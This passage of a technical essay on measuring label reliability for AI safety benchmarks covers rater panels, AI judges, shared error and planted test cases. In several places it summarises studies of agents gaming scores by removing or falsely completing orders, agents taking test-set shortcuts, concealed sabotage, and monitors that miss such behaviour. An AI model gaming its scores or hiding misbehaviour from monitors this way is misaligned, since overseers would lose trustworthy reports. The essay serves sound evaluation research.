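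The system-by-judge variance matters even though it is the smallest. A judge that favors one system's style will probably favor it on every item, so adding items only measures that preference more precisely. With one judge, the coefficient is 0.46 for 30 items and about 0.58 for 300. Adding a second judge at 30 items raises it by about as much. With one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60, however many items there are.

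How serious this is depends heavily on the judges. Anand included a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. With only the six current judges, the maximum for one judge rises to 0.80 on MT-Bench and 0.83–0.93 on the other sets. In a matched comparison, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers also raised the maximum, from 0.62 to 0.80.

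Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of scoring each one, raised the maximum to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems. The judges hardly differed in which systems they preferred. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a builder who uses comparisons has to run each one in both orders.

The reliability ceiling also depends on whether a "system" means a model or a model combined with a prompt configuration. On MT-Bench, prompt configurations accounted for 56% of the variance between systems. When Anand measured differences between the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations, the ceiling for one judge fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A benchmark that separates good prompts from bad ones may therefore be poor at separating models.

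Anand's judges scored general quality, and the components for safety labels could be very different. The same algebra still applies, including to human reviewers. If a reviewer distrusts an agent because its status reports are terse, the distrust will affect their labels on all of the agent's runs.

### DICES and the shortage of G studies

Most safety datasets can't support a G study because each transcript has only a few labels, from whichever raters were available. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, DICES-350, which was built to study how different people judge the safety of chatbots. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, recruited in the United States across age and ethnic groups, rated every conversation.

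The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 complete sets of ratings. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them made the overall verdict "unsafe". About 33% of the overall verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

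The crossed design, with this many raters, would give a precise estimate of how much raters vary in strictness. Since every demographic group saw the same conversations, a builder could also split that variance into differences between groups and differences within them. But the main dataset has only one rating session per conversation, so it can't separate a rater's lasting opinion from a momentary slip. It also has only one set of questions, so it can't show how much the rubric matters.

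Aroyo and colleagues don't report variance components, and they show agreement between raters in a chart comparing ethnic groups. The averages should still be very reliable. Even if one label had a reliability of 0.10, the average of 104 labels would reach 0.92 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

Even a reliable average reflects only the judgments of the group that gave the ratings. The company's safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the experts said "unsafe" on 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. Chance differences between raters could explain some disagreements where the crowd was nearly split, but not why they were so lopsided. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, so recruiting another hundred members of the public wouldn't remove the disagreement.

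A brief search found no G study of human labels on red-team attacks or agents' runs. The nearest example is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applies the method to AI models' safety scores. It crossed five models with four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. The coefficient for ranking the models was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

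About 59% of the variance came from models doing well on one benchmark and poorly on another. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't base deployment decisions on a single combined safety score, though five models are too few to show whether such a score is reliable. A similar study of labels would also need to include raters as a facet.

### More raters or more transcripts

A builder who can pay for 3,000 labels could put one on each of 3,000 transcripts or ten on each of 300. The invented variances from earlier make it possible to compare these designs. Suppose a detector's true correlation with the consensus scores is 0.80, and the builder corrects its measured correlation for label error. If the relative coefficient $R_k$ is already known, the rough 95% margin of error with $n$ transcripts is

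$$\pm\,1.96 \times \frac{1 - 0.80^2\,R_k}{\sqrt{n\,R_k}}$$

| Raters per transcript | Transcripts | Limit on the measured correlation | Margin of error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.67 | ±0.038 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.79 | ±0.038 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.85 | ±0.040 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.90 | ±0.043 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.94 | ±0.051 |

Extra raters make the benchmark look better by raising detectors' scores, but they don't make it more precise, because the smaller number of transcripts cancels the benefit. Single labels come out marginally ahead here only because the formula treats $R_k$ as known. A builder can't estimate $R_k$ from one label per transcript, but can do so with two or three while losing almost no precision.

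Adding raters is more worthwhile when raters agree less. If a single label had a reliability of 0.10, the margin would be about ±0.10 for any number of raters from one to ten. Adding raters also makes more sense when transcripts are expensive to produce, which can be the case for long agent runs.

Published simulations seem to conflict on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings of AI systems across repeated studies than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when comparing two models, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than using more items with fewer ratings each.

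The choice of score explains much of the difference. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with several scores on the same datasets. They resampled real ratings to simulate a good model, randomly changed 30% of its responses to simulate a worse one, and tested whether each score could be used to tell the two apart. One score measured how closely a model matched the spread of human ratings on each item, and estimating that spread takes many ratings. On DICES, the smallest budget that worked for this score was 1,000 ratings, and the best allocation was 100 raters for each of ten conversations. On a collection of social media comments, one rating per comment was best when the score was accuracy against the most common label.

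Ten transcripts would be a poor test of a safety monitor. The simulated model's errors fell at random across all the items, so a few items were enough to reveal them, but a real monitor's errors tend to cluster. The monitor might miss every case of one unusual kind of sabotage, and a benchmark with no example of that kind would not reveal that failure.

Pandita and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring that the same people rated many items. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the score, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) The social media comments came in batches of 20 that shared raters. When the analysis accounted for this, the smallest number of ratings that was enough for accuracy rose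 from 500 to 2,500. When a few people do all the labelling, their habits affect every item, so their labels provide less independent evidence than the same number of labels from many people.

In a crossed design, the same raters label every transcript, so differences in their strictness don't affect how the transcripts rank. These differences no longer cancel in a nested design, where each transcript has its own raters. With the invented variances and three labels per transcript, nesting lowers the coefficient for ranking transcripts from 0.71 to 0.68. It also prevents the analysis from separating strictness from raters' reactions to particular transcripts.

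But a crossed design with few raters is much worse for estimating how common unsafe behaviour is. If the same three people label all 1,000 transcripts, the estimated share is only 14%, with a standard error of about six percentage points. Almost all of that error comes from how strict those three people happen to be. If 30 people label 100 transcripts each, still with three labels per transcript, the standard error falls to two points.

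A sensible plan is to start with a crossed sample, with perhaps 20 raters labeling the same 50 to 100 transcripts, and use it to estimate the components. The builder can then divide the remaining transcripts among the whole pool of raters, with enough overlap to adjust for how strict each rater is. Publishing an anonymous identifier for each rater lets other researchers repeat the analysis, but Pandita and colleagues found that many public datasets leave these identifiers out.

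### What AI raters add

AI raters can label every transcript under several rubrics at far lower cost than human raters, which makes large crossed designs affordable. But AI raters are useful only if their labels vary for acceptable reasons, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Song and colleagues had seven AI models mark the same essays as the two people. The AI raters differed less in overall strictness than the people did, but they disagreed more about which students were better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient was 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for people. Comparing only average marks would have made the AI raters seem more consistent. These models are now old, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

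AI raters did better than humans in Anand's more recent comparison. Using news summaries, Anand compared the variance from raters favouring particular systems with the variance between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Anand warns that the comparison covers only one quality in one dated summarisation task, which probably makes the AI judges look better than they are.

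In the essay study, one person and two AI raters gave more reliable scores than three AI raters. For the emails, though, one person and one AI rater did better than one person and two AI raters. Song and colleagues gave every rater's marks equal weight, so adding the second AI rater reduced the person's share of the total from a half to a third. A benchmark builder with a mixed panel can avoid this by setting the weights from the variance components.

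AI raters can also differ from people in ways that a panel of AI raters won't show. Thousands of people had already completed a ten-question survey about hateful comments. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same survey to nine AI models and used the many-facet Rasch model to compare their strictness with people's. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Across a wider set of 33 AI models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to people in strictness.

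The differences also depended on the question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their overall strictness predicted, but most were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally. A builder who asks only for an overall verdict would conclude that AI raters flag comments too readily, but might conclude the opposite after asking about specific severe harms.

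The prompt and the group a comment targeted also affected the models' ratings. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to choose the more hateful answers, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing a rating over the one just below it by almost half. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted.

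A G study of AI raters alone would detect the question-order effect if the builder varied the order, but it would miss a habit that all the models share, because it estimates only how raters differ. The builder therefore needs people to label some of the same transcripts, and should estimate the components separately for people and AI raters.

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, tested larger panels of up to 32 judges. Each judge was a copy of a model with a different persona, such as a nurse or a physicist, and it talked to a chatbot about 15 tasks and scored the chatbot's answers. Reliability rose from 0.29 for one judge to 0.62 for four, 0.77 for eight and 0.93 for 32. The paper describes this as a logarithmic curve, but the values almost exactly match what the Spearman–Brown formula gives from the single-judge figure.

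Those numbers don't transfer directly to labelling transcripts. The object of measurement was the task, so 0.93 measures how well the panel could tell which tasks the chatbot handled better. Each judge scored its own conversation instead of a shared transcript, so the residual, which made up 71% of the variance, includes real differences between the conversations as well as disagreement about quality. Only 0.3% came from some judges being stricter overall. The personas made no difference to the curve, since 32 identical judges without personas also went from about 0.30 to 0.93.

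When the budget limits the number of AI calls, Anand's components imply that it is better to add judges than to repeat runs of the same judge. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 calls was 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten. One run per judge was best at every budget. A builder who repeats runs to measure a judge's stability should check that each repeat generates a new response. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeats returned a stored copy of an earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

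The best panel size also depends on whether the team wants a stable score or a list of problems. Jung and Na's judges recorded the faults they noticed. A panel of eight had 82% of the full panel's reliability but found only 42% as many distinct faults. Nobody verified that each fault was real, so the 42% figure may partly reflect false alarms. Even so, a team looking for unknown failures probably needs a larger panel than one tracking an average score.

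## Checking whether raters agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 agent runs. The agent misbehaves openly in 100 of them, misbehaves and hides it in another 100, and behaves safely in the other 800. Raters flag 95% of the open cases. The concealed cases look safe to them, so they flag only 1% of those, the same rate as for safe runs. Two raters will agree on 97% of the runs. Reliability is 0.85, which puts the highest possible correlation with the labels at 0.92.

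A detector that flags only the 100 open cases reaches 0.92, although it misses half the misbehaviour. A detector that flags all 200 unsafe runs and nothing else gets 0.62, because the labels contradict just over half of its flags. Anyone choosing by these scores would pick the worse detector. Adding more raters from the same pool wouldn't help, since they would miss the same runs.

### How shared error enters the correlation

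Let $G$ be the true value of the target for a transcript, such as how serious a violation was, and let $S$ be the error that every rater in the pool makes on that transcript. The consensus score is $T = G + S$. One rater's label is

$$L = G + S + E$$

where $E$ is that rater's own error. If $G$ and $S$ are unrelated, reliability is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

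Shared error is in the numerator, so more of it makes the labels look more reliable. For a detector with score $f$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(f, L) = \mathrm{cov}(f, G) + \mathrm{cov}(f, S)$$

If the same things mislead the detector and the raters, the last term is positive and raises the detector's score. Dividing by $\sqrt{R}$ corrects for $E$ but not for $S$.

Suppose $G$ accounts for 50% of the variance in labels, $S$ for 30% and $E$ for 20%. The shared error, $S$, might come from raters trusting any agent that writes a confident final report. Reliability is then 0.80. Three detectors would score as follows.

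| What the detector's score follows | Correlation with labels | After correction | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| The target plus the shared error | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| The shared error only | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The third detector measures only how confident the report sounds, yet its corrected correlation is 0.61. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives a version of Spearman's correction that subtracts an extra term for correlated errors. To use it, a builder has to know the size of the shared error, which can't be estimated from agreement between raters.

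Shared error can also inflate measured recall. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which researchers judge a new test that detects 80% of true cases against an older test that detects half of them and gives no false positives. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results correlate at 0.4 among people who have the disease, measured sensitivity rises to 96%. Measured recall would be inflated in the same way for a detector that finds the same easy cases as the raters.

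*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives a real example. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and about 5% of its verdicts were wrong. The paper calculated a coefficient for how consistently the ten items ranked the answers. Error-free marking gave 0.523, and scattering the same number of errors at random would have lowered this to about 0.47. But the judge's errors clustered within answers, and its coefficient was 0.522, so the coefficient alone gave no sign that the judge had made any mistakes.

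### How much a panel is worth

Averaging several raters cancels their separate errors but keeps the ones they share. If each rater's total error, $S + E$, has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters correlate at $r$, the average error of $n$ raters has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

With independent raters it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth

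$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent raters. As the panel grows, this approaches $1/r$. At $r = 0.5$, three raters are worth 1.5, nine are worth 1.8, and no panel is worth more than two.

In the example with the confident reports, $r$ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Averaging ten raters raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.98, but the correlation between the labels and the target only rises from 0.71 to 0.78.

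In practice, AI judges on a panel can make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The judges' errors correlated at 0.60, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.37 independent judges. On another dataset, frontier judges from different providers had about the same error correlation as judges from one provider, so mixing providers didn't help much.

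On the safety pairs, adding five small, weaker open-weight models to the six frontier judges raised the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to from 1.96 to 3.11, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. On the other dataset, the three frontier judges from different companies were equivalent to far fewer independent judges than the mixed panel of eleven, but they were right more often (93% versus 92%). Hossain and colleagues warn that $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

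In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the answer key. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

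Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks. That comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of the 100 annotators made would count as the right answer. The result for the AI judges doesn't depend on this answer key, since the same panel was worth 1.99 independent judges on a separate test with fixed answers.

Ignoring shared errors also makes comparisons look too certain. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses, using ten judges and 100 items per comparison. In up to 28% of these comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each item once.

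All these values of $r$ are correlations between *errors*, so the researchers needed an answer key to calculate them. A high kappa between two raters could mean that both are usually right or that both are usually wrong about the same transcripts.

### An approval that two judges got wrong

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, built a benchmark for monitors that look for leaks between customers of a shared AI service. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives either that user's own or another customer's. The benchmark was supposed to contain no clue about whose detail it was, so that a monitor reading a single transcript could only guess. Two frontier models checked and approved all 40 domains, each covering one kind of detail.

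Raw agreement between the two judges was 100%. Kappa is undefined here because both judges always said "yes", so their expected chance agreement was also 100%. Xu then ran a sign test, which counts how often a difference goes in one direction. In 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranked one. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large values, without identifying which customer they belonged to.

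Xu rebuilt the benchmark so that a random draw decides which value belongs to whom. This overturned three of the study's own findings. For example, monitors that had the user's true record scored 90% on the original benchmark, but only 68% once the random draw removed the clue to the answer.

The two judges had been asked whether the examples looked plausible, and the examples did. A benchmark builder should check for this kind of flaw by measuring, for example, whether unsafe transcripts are longer than safe ones, come from different agents, or contain different words. If a rule that ignores the agent's behaviour can predict the labels, a detector can use the same rule.

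### When a narrower rubric makes labels worse

Narrowing a question raises agreement among raters but misses some of the agents the benchmark's builder wants to catch. For example, asking whether an agent wrote down a plan to deceive the user, instead of whether it deceived the user, misses agents that deceived without writing down a plan.

Raising a test's reliability can lower its validity, which Jane Loevinger called the attenuation paradox in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) reports that Tucker had already analysed it in 1946, using a test whose questions are all equally hard. If every question became perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all. The only possible scores would be zero and full marks, so the test could no longer distinguish a good student from an excellent one.

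Safety checklists can have the same problem. Ten questions about whether an agent deleted files will get very consistent answers but provide little more information than one.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the paradox is real but that people greatly exaggerate how often it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests. With a more suitable measure of validity, it also occurs over a smaller range. Lord's reply is less reassuring for safety rubrics, because a builder who narrows the question changes what the raters are judging as well as how consistently they judge it. The two effects pull in opposite directions:

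$$\mathrm{corr}(L, G) = \mathrm{corr}(T, G) \times \sqrt{R}$$

Suppose the broad question has a reliability of 0.50 and its consensus score correlates at 0.95 with real deception. The figures for the narrow question are 0.90 and 0.60. A single label then correlates with real deception at 0.67 under the broad question and 0.57 under the narrow one. With five raters per transcript, the correlation rises to 0.87 for the broad question but only to 0.59 for the narrow one. The builder should keep the broad question here and pay for more raters.

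Measuring $R$ is easy, but to estimate $\mathrm{corr}(T, G)$ the builder needs some transcripts whose true status is known from another source.

### Labels from records and planted cases

People can miss concealed misbehaviour even when they are looking for it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors separated sabotaged from honest research transcripts with an AUROC of only 0.59. Labels for this kind of behaviour therefore shouldn't depend on a reader noticing it.

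Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, took labels from a log instead. An agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see its score, the share of orders marked complete. It could raise the score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The host computer logged every action. A program then replayed the log, undid any such manipulation and checked whether the score fell, which would show that the manipulation had raised it.

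This procedure separates cases that have similar scores. In one demonstration, three scripted runs all showed a perfect score when only half the orders were right. One agent made honest mistakes, one marked unfinished orders complete, and one removed them from the list. Undoing the manipulation halved the score in the last two runs but left the first unchanged.

Kezendirane scripted 25 runs with a new trick, in which the agent completed extra orders that nobody had asked for to raise its completion rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of them under either prompt, even though most of its explanations mentioned the extra work and one of the prompts defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. A panel of copies of this monitor would probably have agreed almost perfectly that all 25 runs were fine. That agreement would have hidden the failure, which was detected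 here because the correct answer for each run was known.

A small Llama model given the same logs flagged all 25 runs that used the trick and none of the 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But all its explanations described orders being removed, which had not happened, so there is little reason to expect its flags to stay correct for a different trick.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tempted agents to misbehave instead of planting the misbehaviour itself. Agents had to build prediction models, and each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. A large gap between the public and hidden scores is evidence that the agent used the shortcut.

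Two AI judges agreed on 94% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult runs. On the 23 of these where the judges agreed and everyone gave a clear answer, the judges' verdict matched the human label only 18 times, so their agreement was not enough to establish the right answer on hard cases. Their error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than 5 in 23, because the researchers chose hard cases for people to label.

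The gap isn't enough to identify cheating in every case either. In the tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be cheating and 0.5 points for the rest. But about 70% of the runs judged honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, so a small gap is weak evidence of cheating. The judges also saw the hidden scores, so the match between their verdicts and the gap is not independent evidence that the verdicts were right.

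A builder can use planted cases to measure shared error directly. Suppose 100 planted violations are mixed in with ordinary transcripts, and two raters each miss 20 of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same transcript about four times. If they both miss 15, their errors correlate at

$$r = \frac{0.15 - 0.20^2}{0.20 \times 0.80} = 0.69$$

and no panel of such raters is worth more than about 1.5 independent ones on cases like these. The sample needs to be fairly large. If raters catch all of 30 planted cases, the 95% interval for their miss rate still extends to 12%.

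Planted pairs can test whether raters respond to the right things. The builder makes one edit to a transcript that should change its label and another that changes only its style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven AI judges this way, using human annotators to decide which way each change in meaning should move the verdict. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. The first score means little without the second, because a judge that gave every transcript the same verdict would ignore every irrelevant change.

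### Raters with different information

Raters who see the same incomplete evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. A simple check is to give some of them more evidence and see whether their labels change.

Xu's corrected benchmark is an extreme case because a single transcript contains no information about whether a leak occurred. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity for AI monitors given different evidence.

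| Evidence | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and a second run with another customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the user's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

The rule told monitors to block the response if the two values differed. Monitors saw only one transcript and had to imagine the second run, so they performed at chance. More monitors, however good, would not have helped. Some would also have agreed with each other for bad reasons, since one model approved 98% of the leaks and another blocked 81% of the clean responses. When Xu offered a "cannot verify" option, which was always the right answer, the models chose it only 13% of the time. A builder therefore can't count on raters to report that evidence is missing.

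More information doesn't always improve the labels. Kezendirane gave monitors the full log, either alone or with a summary of what each action had changed. Under one of the two prompts, adding the summary helped the small Llama model catch 13 of 14 manipulation attempts, up from 10, but it also wrongly flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, up from 10. Under the same prompt, Gemini caught only 6 attempts with the summary, down from 10. A change in labels therefore shows that they depend on the evidence provided, but the builder still needs cases with known answers to find out which version is better.

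Human raters can be split in the same way, with one group reading only the agent's final report and another reading the full log. If both groups approve a run, the second approval is stronger evidence than it would be if both had read the same material. Neither group should see an automatic verdict.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed a more systematic check in 1959. The builder measures at least two traits with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, different measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity).

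Suppose human raters and an automatic log check both score the same runs for deceiving the user and for exceeding authority. The correlations below are invented.

| | Raters: deception | Raters: authority | Logs: deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: authority | 0.70 | | |
| Logs: deception | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Logs: authority | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The two methods agree fairly well about authority (0.60) but poorly about deception (0.35). The raters' labels for authority and deception correlate at 0.70, although the two kinds of misbehaviour appear only weakly related in the logs. The raters' deception labels even correlate more strongly with the log measure of authority than with the log measure of deception. The most likely explanation is that raters decide an agent is bad and then mark it down on everything. Their deception labels would still be highly reliable if they all did this.

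The problem could also be in the log check. If it catches only crude deception, it will correlate poorly with good human labels. The matrix shows that the two methods measure different things, but the builder has to read the transcripts where they differ to find out why.

The methods also need different weaknesses. Two AI judges with different prompts are a poor choice, since their errors may be closely related. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main criterion for this reason, and separately reported how well AI judges matched those ratings. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) suggests changing the language of the test. For an oversight benchmark, one could check whether a judge gives the same verdict on a transcript after it is translated.

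### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

The strongest argument against planted cases is that they may not contain the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make this argument about strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They say researchers don't yet have enough examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

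One common way to produce examples of lying is to train a model to give wrong answers under some condition, such as when the user's name is Alice. The answers are false, but the model may have learned an automatic response, with no aim of misleading Alice. Another way is to put the model in a story that encourages lying, but it may then just be playing a character. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

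Recorded events have the same limitation. Kezendirane acknowledges that replaying the log can't distinguish deliberate gaming from confusion. As in the calculator experiment, the builder knows a fact about the run and has to infer the rest.

Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to narrow down the explanation for a model's behaviour. If a model misleads a user only when the user seems likely to believe it, a simple reflex becomes a less plausible explanation. They also consider labelling false statements instead of deceptive intent, using the model's written reasoning, and collecting cases from real use. They expect all of these to help but none to be enough alone. Cases from real use are the most natural, but labelling them still depends on someone's interpretation.

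How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Planted runs are close to ideal for testing whether a detector notices that an agent removed orders from a list, but good results on them are weak evidence that it can recognise a scheming agent. Poor results are more informative, provided the planted runs aren't strange in ways that real ones wouldn't be, because raters who miss a plain violation in a realistic run will probably miss a hidden one too.

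A builder can reduce the doubt by planting several different kinds of case and reporting the results for each. In Kezendirane's study, a two-rule check caught all 14 attempts to use the known tricks, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures, but missed all 25 runs with the new trick. An average over both kinds would have hidden that the check never caught the new trick.

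## Judging a published benchmark from its reported figures

Someone deciding how far to trust a benchmark often has only the published paper, which gives a few percentages and no individual labels. They can still learn a lot from those percentages if they state their assumptions and check how much the answer depends on them.

### Two raters and an AI judge

For an audit, Jia and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the building-permit example, had two people label each of 160 transcripts. The two labels were the same for 80.0% of the transcripts. The AI judge, GPT-5.4, matched 78.1% of the 320 individual labels and 85.2% of the verdicts on which both people agreed.

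It would be easy to conclude that 80% is the limit and that the judge has almost reached it. To test this, suppose that every label has the same chance $q$ of being right, whether the run is safe or unsafe, and that the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.80$$

This rearranges to $(2q-1)^2 = 0.60$, so

$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.60}}{2} = 0.887$$

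A flawless judge would match about 284 of the 320 labels, or 88.7%. That is four fewer than the maximum of 288 calculated earlier, because both raters are probably wrong on about two transcripts, which adds up to four wrong labels.

Now let $p$ be the actual judge's accuracy. The judge matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so if its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors,

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.781$$

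$$2p-1 = \frac{2 \times 0.781 - 1}{2q-1} = \frac{0.5625}{0.775} = 0.726$$

The judge's corrected accuracy is therefore about 86%, or roughly 22 mistakes in 160 transcripts. A rough 95% interval is 80% to 93%, so the judge may be better or worse than a single rater, whose estimated accuracy is 89%.

The 85.2% follows from the other two figures, so it adds no further evidence. The judge necessarily matched 32 labels on the split transcripts, so its other 218 matches must come from the 256 labels on the agreed ones, and 218/256 is 85.2%. A flawless judge would score about 98% on those transcripts.

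### The missing label frequencies

Jia and colleagues don't report kappa for the audit or the share of audited runs that people labelled unsafe. Without that share, readers can't calculate kappa from the 80% agreement.

| Share of labels that are "unsafe" | Kappa between raters | Limit on a judge's correlation | Share of "unsafe" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 89% |
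| 20% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 50% |

The raters are equally accurate in both rows, and kappa differs only because of the base rate. The benchmark's overall unsafe rate is 47.1%, so kappa would be about 0.60 if the audited runs had the same rate. But the rate varies from under 10% for two Claude agents to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, so kappa could depend heavily on which agents were audited.

The paper also doesn't report whether the judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms, which affects how to read the benchmark's main result. If the judge is wrong on 14% of runs and all its errors are misses, a measured unsafe rate of 47% means a true rate of about 61%. If all the errors are false alarms, the true rate is about 33%.

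A judge that wrongly flagged 14% of safe runs would give a perfectly behaved agent an unsafe rate of 14%. Yet each Claude agent's unsafe rate, averaged across GPT-5.4 and three other AI judges, was below 10%. GPT-5.4 therefore probably flags fewer than 14% of safe runs, at least on these agents' runs, so misses may account for more of its errors. A table of how often the judge and the raters chose each label would be much better evidence.

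### How far the assumptions matter

The raters may share some of their mistakes. If their errors correlate at $r$, they disagree on a share $2q(1-q)(1-r)$ of transcripts. With 20% disagreement and $r = 0.3$, the estimate of each rater's accuracy falls to 83%. The estimate of the judge's accuracy then depends on whether the judge shares those mistakes.

Some transcripts may also be much harder than others. In an extreme case, every rater labels 60% of the transcripts correctly and tosses a coin on the other 40%. Two raters would again disagree on 20% overall.

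| Assumption | Score of a flawless judge | Actual judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every transcript | 89% | 86% |
| Raters' errors correlate at 0.3, judge's errors unrelated | 83% | 93% |
| Raters' and judge's errors all correlate at 0.3 | 83% | 79% |
| Raters always right on 60%, coin tosses on 40% | 80% | 97% on the clear transcripts |

All four rows fit the published percentages exactly. In the last row, the limit equals the agreement between people, because no verdict can match more than half the labels on a coin-toss transcript. For comparable raters with independent errors, the last row gives the lowest possible limit and the first row gives the highest, so 80% agreement puts the limit somewhere between 80% and 89%.

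Four labels per transcript would help to separate the first row from the last. Three wouldn't be enough, because all three raters would agree on 70% of transcripts in both cases. With four, the first row predicts a 2–2 split on 6% of transcripts and the last row predicts 15%, or about 10 and 24 of the 160. The audit already had four annotators, working in two fixed pairs. Having all four label every transcript would have doubled the number of labels from 320 to 640.

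There is some evidence that the AI judges share errors. Jia and colleagues report that most pairs of their four judges agreed on more than 85% of runs. If each judge were right 86% of the time and their errors were independent, two judges would agree on only 76% of runs. Another judge with independent errors would need an accuracy of about 98% to agree with GPT-5.4 on 85% of runs. That seems unlikely for the other three, which are older models.

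We can't tell from the audit whether the annotators and the judge make the same errors. In the published examples, the simulated tools' outputs include a flag showing that the agent called a forbidden tool. The annotators received the tool outputs and the judge received the full record, so the flag could have led both to the same errors. A benchmark builder could remove such flags from the transcripts and check whether the labels change.

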